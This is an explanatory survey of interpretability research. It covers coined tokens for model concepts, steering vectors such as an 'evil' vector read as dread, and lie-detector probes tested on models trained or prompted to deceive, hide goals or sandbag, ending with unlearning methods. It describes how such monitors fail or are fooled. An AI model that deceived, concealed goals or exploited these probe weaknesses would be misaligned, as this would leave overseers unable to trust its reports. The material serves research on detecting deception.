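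They consider the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They reply that it should widen, because systems that outperform people will have concepts that people lack. Another objection is that English can already describe anything, given enough words. They accept that this may be true but answer that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine, just as it would be hard to manage without the word "house". This is a good reason to coin words, but it weakens the title's claim, because a long description in existing words could still be accurate.

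Each concept needs its own evidence about whether its everyday name fits. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* that Mistral 7B produced more harassing text when it edited passages to be "witty", and that Llama 3 8B wrote dishonest articles when asked for "enthusiastic" ones. Other names seem to fit well. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that a token trained to make a model answer in French was closer to the word "French" than to any other word in the vocabulary, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52.

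### Putting the definition back into a prompt

A model can make up a definition, so Hewitt and colleagues introduced plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new token in the prompt with the model's own definition and measures whether the same behaviour follows. For example, if the model gives "unrivaled" as a synonym for ~flattery, the researcher asks it for "an unrivaled answer" and scores how flattering the response is.

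For longer definitions, they put twelve questions about the token to Gemma. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed:

| Training answers | Token | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| short | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
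| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| factually wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |

Long definitions averaged 83%, not far below the tokens themselves, while the best single words averaged 39%.

But a definition can pass plug-in evaluation without being right. The token for wrong answers was trained on answers with factual errors or fatal flaws, while Gemma's long definition called for random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. The definition still closed 127% of the gap, because a judge that scores wrongness gives high marks to both gibberish and plausible mistakes. Plug-in evaluation could tell the two apart only if it also measured something on which they differ, such as fluency.

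The long definitions may also have succeeded partly because Gemini condensed them. Gemma's replies about ~flattery contained flattery, and its replies about the "like" token were full of "like", so Gemini could have inferred the behaviour from these examples even if Gemma's descriptions were wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like". They could test this by removing the behaviour from the replies before Gemini summarises them.

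### How "lack" came to mean "brief"

Hewitt and colleagues thought of plug-in evaluation after an informal experiment in which they trained a token on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. Gemma's response falsely described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed words such as "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". According to a blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers first considered this a failure because they had hoped for words like "short" or "concise".

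Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for "a lack answer". The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but produce similar behaviour in models. According to the blog post, "lack" described the token better than "single-sentence", because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone.

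Not every noun in that position makes the model answer briefly. Among the other synonyms, "record" left the length unchanged at 42.8 sentences, and "citation" reduced it only to 37.1. This is a partial check on whether "lack" shortens answers because an odd noun confuses the model. A stronger control would try a few hundred random nouns and count how many shorten answers as much as "lack" does.

The effect on Gemini is striking, but it is weak evidence about the token, which Gemini had never encountered. It suggests that models treat the English word "lack" in this position as a request for brevity. Gemma may have offered the word because it had some access to what the token did, or it may have derived it from the Greek it invented.

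Many of the other synonyms seem to describe the word each token started as before training. The "like" token started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap, so some of the success of "exact" and "precise" may come from the starting word rather than from what the token learned.

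Training can overcome the influence of the starting word. Park and colleagues started both of their tokens from "general", yet Mistral gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for one and "childlike" and "simple" for the other. It also described child-friendly answers with the made-up word "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that this was a failed attempt to produce the new token, which had appeared in the training questions but never in the answers. A researcher could train the same concept from several starting words and consider only the synonyms that recur.

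### An "evil" vector described as dread

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim regard probes and steering vectors as tools for concepts that people and machines already share. In 2026, researchers writing on an online forum tested this with persona vectors. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a word for the effect of its own "evil" vector.

Chen and colleagues introduced the recipe for such vectors in 2025, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe it for the same model:

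1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the conversation. One side of each pair asks for evil, with phrases such as "Prioritize cruelty in your answers". The other asks for kindness, honesty or care for humanity.
2. Ask the model 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
3. Average the activations over each answer at one layer, the 20th in this case, and subtract the mean for the kind answers from the mean for the evil ones.
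4. Steer the model with the result on 20 new questions, and have GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

The forum researchers followed this recipe, and their vector passed the usual checks that "evil" was the right name for it. The steered answers scored 92.89 for evil. When the unmodified model read the steered text, its activations extended much farther along the vector than they did for normal text. The same was true of text from the evil prompts.

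The researchers next trained two new tokens. They trained the first on the prompted evil answers used to build the vector, and the model described it as evil. They trained the second on answers the model gave under steering. When they questioned the model about this second token and had another model summarise the replies, the summary was mostly about existential dread, with evil as a minor theme. Yet answers written with the second token scored 80.21 for evil and lay more than two standard deviations farther along the "evil" vector than the steered answers did.

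To find out whether dread alone would register on the vector, they prompted the model to be "dreadful but not evil". Asked how to become powerful, it called power "a grim mirage" and dwelt on an uncaring cosmos, but suggested no harm. Such answers scored only 18.71 for evil, yet they lay about as far along the vector as the steered ones. The researchers repeated the test for sycophancy and for hallucination, meaning a tendency to make up facts:

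| Vector's name | Model's description of the token | Trait score when steered | Prompt without the trait | Trait score with that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evil | dread | 92.89 | dreadful but not evil | 18.71 |
| sycophancy | warmth | 89.13 | warm but not sycophantic | 55.37 |
| hallucination | mysticism | high | mystical, no invention | no large drop |

In all three cases, text from the last kind of prompt lay far along the vector. The researchers conclude that the "evil" vector is better understood as a dread vector that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely.

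### Does the vector represent dread?

The experiment gives good evidence that the vector isn't specific to evil. Gloomy text with little malice should not score as high as text from a model steered to be evil, and a drop from 92.89 to 18.71 is too large to attribute to an inconsistent judge. The evidence is weaker for sycophancy, because text with a score of 55.37 is still fairly sycophantic. The hallucination scores may be wrong. The mystical answers often corrected a false claim and then played along with it, such as by imagining President Kennedy meeting aliens, and the judge counted this as making things up.

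The claim that the vector represents dread instead of evil goes further than the evidence. Suppose the vector gave equal weight to cruelty and gloom, so that a text's position along it was proportional to the sum of the two. A text with 6 units of each would have the same position as one with 12 units of gloom and no cruelty, or 12 of cruelty and no gloom, so a high position can't show which is responsible. The researchers also tried the opposite prompt, "evil but not dreadful", and those answers were only slightly less distinct from normal text than the dreadful ones. They call this mild evidence for dread, but it fits a mixture of the two at least as well.

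Both kinds of text might also share something else, such as a theatrical style. One commenter on the post suggested this, arguing that people who do evil mostly talk like everyone else, and that someone who talked like the vector's training text would seem "emo" or "dramatic". This is plausible because the prompts instruct the model to show malice and hatred openly. If so, the vector may summarize its examples accurately, but the examples themselves don't match the word "evil". Testing text that is melodramatic but neither gloomy nor cruel would help separate these explanations.

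Steering itself may have added some of the dread. Izawa and colleagues found that text soon becomes incoherent as a trait is amplified. With the usual method in this same model, the highest evil scores they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above averaged only 14.3. The second token was trained on steered answers that scored over 90 for evil, which had therefore probably lost a good deal of coherence. It may have learned the side effects of strong steering along with the meaning of the vector. The forum researchers report that their tokens produced better scores than steering did at several strengths, but a more relevant test would be whether a token trained on gently steered text also comes out as dread.

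The prompts also differed, with five pairs of brief instructions producing the evil examples and a single detailed prompt producing the dreadful ones. More detail may push text farther along a vector. The researchers advise against reading much into which group lies farther out. But the difference in prompts doesn't explain why text with so little evil in it lies far from normal text at all.

The model's description of the token is weaker evidence than these measurements. When asked an open question, the model often treated the new token as a typo, so the researchers started its answer for it with words like "Sure, some synonyms are". Hewitt and colleagues did the same in their questionnaire. This opening forces the model to supply a meaning whether or not it has one, though it doesn't suggest dread in particular. All of these results also come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and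 larger models may represent evil differently.

The comments on sycophancy were more favourable. One reader pointed out that Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that steering with a "loving" vector increases sycophancy, so "warmth" was less surprising than it seemed. The post's author replied with the model's synonyms for the sycophancy token, which included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Independent work with a different method thus also links sycophancy with affection. Another reader was more cautious, suggesting that the results might mainly show how much unintended meaning steering vectors carry and how hard it is to train a token that the model will describe faithfully.

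### The model's definition against the human label

The test favors the label "evil", so a high score is weak evidence for the label. The researcher writes prompts from a definition of evil and builds the vector from the answers, and then a judge scores the steered text against nearly the same definition. A high score shows that steering reproduces what the prompts were written to elicit. It can't show whether the vector also responds to something outside the definition, because nobody has tested for that.

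"Dread" was useful because it came from outside this circle. But the model's definitions have failed in ways that human labels wouldn't. No researcher would have labelled the wrong-answer token "tiny", for example. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learned, and that it may do worse with concepts less closely tied to particular words. That could make its definition of evil less reliable than its definitions of brevity or the use of "like", since evil is much less closely tied to particular words.

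The model's definition is also in English, so it can mislead just as the label can. If "enthusiastic" leads a model to write dishonest articles, a person may be just as wrong about what the model means by "dread". Plug-in evaluation checks only that the words have the right effect on a model. "Lack" passed that check, but a human reader would have learned nothing from it about single-sentence answers.

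A plug-in test for the "evil" vector would prompt the model for dread without forbidding evil. If the token means dread, the answers should score near the token's 80.21 for evil. A much lower score would mean that the definition leaves out whatever makes the answers evil.

Until someone settles this, how far to trust the label depends on how the vector is used. The label is reliable for getting this model to write evil text, since steering with the vector produces it. A researcher who used the same vector to monitor the model for evil should expect false alarms whenever a user asks for a bleak poem.

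## Testing a probe named for truth or deception

If the "evil" vector would raise false alarms at bleak poems, a probe for dishonesty could have a similar fault. Researchers have built many such probes and call them truth probes, lie detectors or deception probes. These names promise different things. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement that a model outputs despite "knowing" the truth, which leaves out any intent to deceive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for statements that the model believes to be false, even if they happen to be true. The properties come apart in ordinary cases:

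| Case | False? | Believed false? | Asserted? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model denies a hidden goal that it knows it has | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A model repeats a myth from its training text | yes | no | yes | no |
| A model quotes a false sentence in order to correct it | yes | yes | no | no |
| A model plays a flat-earther at the user's request | yes | yes | in character | no |
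| A shopping assistant says nobody has reported faults in a phone, but not that it went on sale today | no | no | yes | yes |
| A model told to lie picks an answer that it wrongly thinks is false | no | yes | yes | yes |

A typical training set contains only cases like the one in the top row, along with honest, true answers. All four properties then change together, so a probe that separates the two groups perfectly could be detecting any of them. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

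Belief is the hardest property to establish, as the philosophers' criteria for it suggest. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or merely learned to say it reflexively. They surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted. If a probe fails on such a model, the test may be at fault rather than the probe.

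### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs examples that someone has labelled true or false, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of them is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

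[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe couldn't distinguish them just by their last word.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Prompts that contained wrong answers to earlier questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to track information inside the model about the correct answer rather than the answer the model was about to give.

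But the formula contains nothing specific to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it equally well. Let h be 1 if a question mentions a banana and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. For a question with a banana, the formula gives

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0

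and it also gives 0 for a question without one. No probe can do better than 0. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS probes learn to detect. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and a substantial number of the probes identified the random word every time. When the researchers instead added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. They caution that the probes may not represent an opinion, since a probe that only checked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer would give the same result.

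Farquhar and colleagues doubt one defence of the approach, that a model should contain only a few truth-like features, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. This argument is speculative, but it would apply even to methods with stricter consistency requirements than CCS.

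The failures also occur without planted words. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes met the consistency requirement, but their accuracy was 50 to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, although about half the sentences in each group were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, despite the subtraction meant to hide it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

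### Probes that turn upside down

The labelled truth probe that failed on negated sentences came from the same study by Levinstein and Herrmann. Before they added negated sentences to its training, its accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37.3% at two of the three layers they tested. This is worse than guessing, so the probe must have been responding to something in the sentences. In its training data, whether a sentence was true nearly always matched whether its claim would be true without the word "not". In negated sentences these are opposites, so a probe that is right about the sentence 37.3% of the time is right about the claim without "not" 62.7% of the time.

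Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) separated the two. They showed that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. A simple formula shows the effect. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one:

score = a·t + b·t·n

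The score is (a + b)t for affirmative statements and (a − b)t for negated ones. A researcher can learn only the sum a + b from affirmative examples. If b is larger than a, the probe ranks affirmative statements perfectly but negated ones backwards. Adding negated statements to the training set lets the researcher find a direction for which b is close to zero.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar ambiguity in probes for models that learned to deceive. Jayabahu used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

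| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, the last two columns are identical for all of the training data. A probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training data, so it would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the columns are opposites, so the outputs we would expect from a truth probe are the opposite of those we would expect from a probe for the prescribed answer.

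Take four conversations with rivals and some made-up probe scores:

| Probe score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There are four ways to pair a conversation with bit 1 and one with bit 0. The conversation with bit 1 scores higher only for 0.6 against 0.4, so the AUROC for the secret bit is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, every comparison reverses and the AUROC is 0.75. In general,

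AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC near 0 for truth therefore means that the probe detects the prescribed answer very well, and the model may still represent the truth.

To check whether the truth was still there, Jayabahu trained other probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, where the two labels differ. The game also used new answer letters in every conversation, so that a probe couldn't succeed by following a letter. The table gives AUROC for the secret bit in new conversations with rivals, at the last layer:

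| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still read the truth perfectly in the first four models, although the third column alone might suggest that they had hidden or erased it. Mistral gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its ally-trained probe didn't invert. Under aliasing, then, a probe may follow either label.

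The probes in the last column had about twice as many training examples as the others, which could explain part of their advantage. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, which would be weak evidence about belief. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation then did no better than guessing up to layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model, but reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe read the result of a computation. However, no model deceived reliably in that version, so the most striking result comes only from bits that the prompt states.

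The perfect score also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. When Jayabahu steered the rewarded Gemma model along the direction found from both kinds of conversation, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Keeping the same probe

Retraining a probe for every condition can cause a false alarm, because researchers can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model's activations or only from the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen system prompts about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. The study trained a probe under one prompt and froze it, then compared it with a newly trained probe under each of the other fourteen. It trained all the probes only on conversations with allies.

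The retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, which suggests that some prompts reversed the representation of truth. The frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on allies, so testing on allies could not have shown which one to trust. On rivals, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had one of 0.986.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu moved probes from the version with a stated bit to the one where the model had to infer it, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. He recommends reporting frozen and retrained probes side by side, and training on both honest and deceptive contexts whenever labelled examples exist. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have no such examples, which seriously limits the second recommendation.

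### Probes on models that play a role

When a chatbot plays a flat-earther, we have to decide whose belief counts, the character's or the assistant's. The secret-bit game avoids this question. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count the default assistant's belief, meaning what the model consistently says when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a character.

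Three open models played 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered every question once as the normal assistant and once in character. A language model checked that the normal answer was right and the persona's answer was clearly wrong, and the paper's first author reviewed the results. This left 8,916 answers, or 1,486 questions with two answers from each of the three models.

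In this form, the system prompt reveals which answers are false, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting only a persona. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that the flat-earther says in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round.

They tested eight earlier probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and adapted one of them for chat. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Its last three columns come from separate tests in which truth runs against some other property:

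| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| the same facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
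| characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
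| new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes look useful in the "separate prompts" column. When both answers use the same persona prompt, several probes' scores drop sharply, and three fall below 0.5.

The probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?" relies most directly on a label, and it is one of the least reliable. Reversing its scores wouldn't fix it, because that would raise its AUROC from 0.196 to 0.804 with separate prompts but lower it from 0.655 to 0.345 with the same persona prompt.

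In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes more probable. In the test of a persona's belief, the system prompt describes someone who privately believes something false and may or may not say so. The compliance test sets truth against a formatting instruction. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

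All but one of the earlier probes have an AUROC well below 0.5 on the compliance test. The true answer always breaks the instruction and the false one always follows it, so the two labels are again complements, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.032 for truth has an AUROC of 0.968 for following the instruction. This fits the probe's training data, in which the truthful answer repeats what the prompt says. Likelihood is a less general explanation, since two of the probes that fail on compliance score 1.000 on the likelihood test.

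Instruction-following may not explain every failure. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had nearly perfect scores on all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 with the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably other confounding properties. The question itself might be one source of confounding, because a flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round could, in character, admit to lying. If so, the probe would be detecting what counts as a lie for the persona. Whether that is an error depends on whether the probe is supposed to detect the model's lies or the persona's.

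The researchers trained the new probe on true and false facts, with and without negations, and on questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In those questions, truth and obedience have opposite labels, as truth and the prescribed answer do with rivals. The probe's perfect scores on the three extra tests are unsurprising, because its training data was designed to separate the same properties. Its score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 on both persona tests in all three models. But every conversation had a single turn, and the probe might be less accurate when a model drifts into a role over a long conversation.

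### Changing the word in the question

Some probes read a model's activations as it answers a question about its own honesty, so a researcher has to choose which word to use in the question. Cooney and colleagues compared three probes, one trained on replies to "Did you lie in the last message", another on replies to a question about being honest, and a third on replies to a question about whether the answer was truthful. They tested the probes on answers from models prompted to lie or to be honest.

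The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The median across models was 0.82 for "lie" and 0.79 for each of the other two, so the word in the question makes little difference on average. Individual models varied more. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, while on some other models "lie" did worse than the alternatives. Each probe was trained on its own question, so the comparison doesn't show whether a probe trained with one word would work with another.

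How the model came to lie made a much larger difference. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and checked for it in their written reasoning. One assumed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The "Did you lie?" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 on prompted lies in the original models. An earlier kind of probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

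Part of this drop comes from where the researchers set the threshold for calling something a lie. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe and from 0.91 to 0.75 for the earlier one. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers kept only lies visible in that reasoning.

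Wording can matter more in small models. Hollinsworth and colleagues used follow-up questions to detect agents that were secretly working on a side task. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 in models from the same family with 9 billion or more.

### Comparing a probe with the words alone

The lexical baselines used to check concept vectors also work for probes, and they are most informative when the test texts contain misleading words. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Structured but Silent* for a property other than truth. Before the model replies, their probes classify a request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking.

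They wrote 220 misleading requests with the help of a language model. One said that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asked how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look something up, but the answer is already in the request. The table shows how often each method got all three requirements right for Llama 3.1 8B, where random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time:

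| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words (single words and word pairs) | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and short strings of letters | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe was 94% accurate on ordinary requests, but a bag-of-words baseline came within 11 points of it, so that result is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap doubled to about 22 points on the misleading requests, so the probe must use something that word counts miss. It also did better than the sentence embeddings. But its accuracy fell by 34 points, so misleading words probably affect it too. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

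A similar test for a lie detector would include honest answers about fraud and betrayal, and false answers about train times. If a bag-of-words classifier did as well as the probe on this set, there would be little reason to call the probe a lie detector.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

If two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, but only one of them has it, the wording can't show which one is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell such denials apart, and their results are the best evidence that probes can detect more than wording.

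They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the context alone shows whether the last reply is false, and the full training set for the probes contained 152,980 of them. Many contain an answer followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", in all four combinations:

| Earlier answer | Reply | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | Yes | no |
| accurate | No | yes |
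| inaccurate | Yes | yes |
| inaccurate | No | no |

Neither the word "Yes" nor the accuracy of the earlier answer predicts the last column on its own, so the probe has to combine them and can't use either as a shortcut. The largest probes were more flexible than a single direction because they combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 in the test with two models that made the same denial, after the researchers removed the written reasoning. They also questioned eight models, each about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had done poorly on them. The new probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers present evidence that this last model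 may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation shows the behaviour. When they added an example of it, the score rose to 0.93.

The evidence also includes falsehoods that nobody planted for the experiment. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and every kind of probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model tested. The probes may have relied partly on official phrasing, so the identical denials are a stronger test.

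The hidden-goal results are limited evidence about probes, for two reasons. First, the researchers kept only lies that showed up in the model's written reasoning, which may have left out the hardest cases. Second, they also asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the probe's 0.908, so the lies could be detected about as well from output probabilities without a probe.

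The probe might also be detecting a familiar subject. A model trained to pursue a goal was trained on many examples about it, so its activations might differ on that subject whether or not it is lying. One of the eight models allows a partial check. When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, this model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With users on the free tier, it behaves normally. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users, so familiarity alone can't explain the probe's success. Familiarity may still contribute, because the AUROC for free users was 0.75.

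Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial isn't a lie, and the probe is correct not to flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would find no sign of deception in a system that misleads its business customers.

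## Testing whether unlearning removed the knowledge or the words

An auditor who questions a model in only one setting can miss what is hidden, and so can someone checking whether a model has forgotten a subject. Suppose a developer uses an unlearning method to remove the Harry Potter books from a model after a copyright complaint. She then asks about Harry Potter's friends and gets a useless answer. The model may have lost the knowledge or only stopped responding to the name.

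She can't specify the knowledge directly, so she gives the method a forget set, a collection of texts that show it what to remove. She usually adds a retain set of other texts, on which the model should behave as before. She uses the label to choose the forget set, collecting texts that are "about Harry Potter" or "about biological hazards".

### Three ways to make a model forget

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the quantity that unlearning minimises as

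L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The retain part is often ordinary training on next-token prediction, so methods differ mostly in the forget part.

The simplest is gradient ascent. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Ordinary training makes forget-set texts more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse by minimising

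L_GA = log p(y | x)

This quantity has no lower limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Training for too long can therefore ruin the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with its original version. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its original one. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. It approaches zero as r shrinks, so the pressure eases off. At the start, when r = 1, NPO pushes a text's log-probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 0.1, the push has halved by the time the text is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times less probable. That sounds like a lot, but for a passage of 200 tokens it means that each token is only about 5% less probable on average.

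Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. It picks a random direction u and pushes the activation h(t) of each forget-set token t at one layer towards c·u, where c sets the length. On the retain set, it keeps activations close to their original values h₀(t):

L_RMU = average of |h(t) − c·u|² over forget tokens + λ × average of |h(t) − h₀(t)|² over retain tokens

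None of these formulas has a term for facts. Each penalises all the tokens in the forget set, so "the" is treated the same way as "Hogwarts". Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, think this is why aggressive unlearning damages a model in general. Models they trained for too long ignored the entire prompt and produced nonsense.

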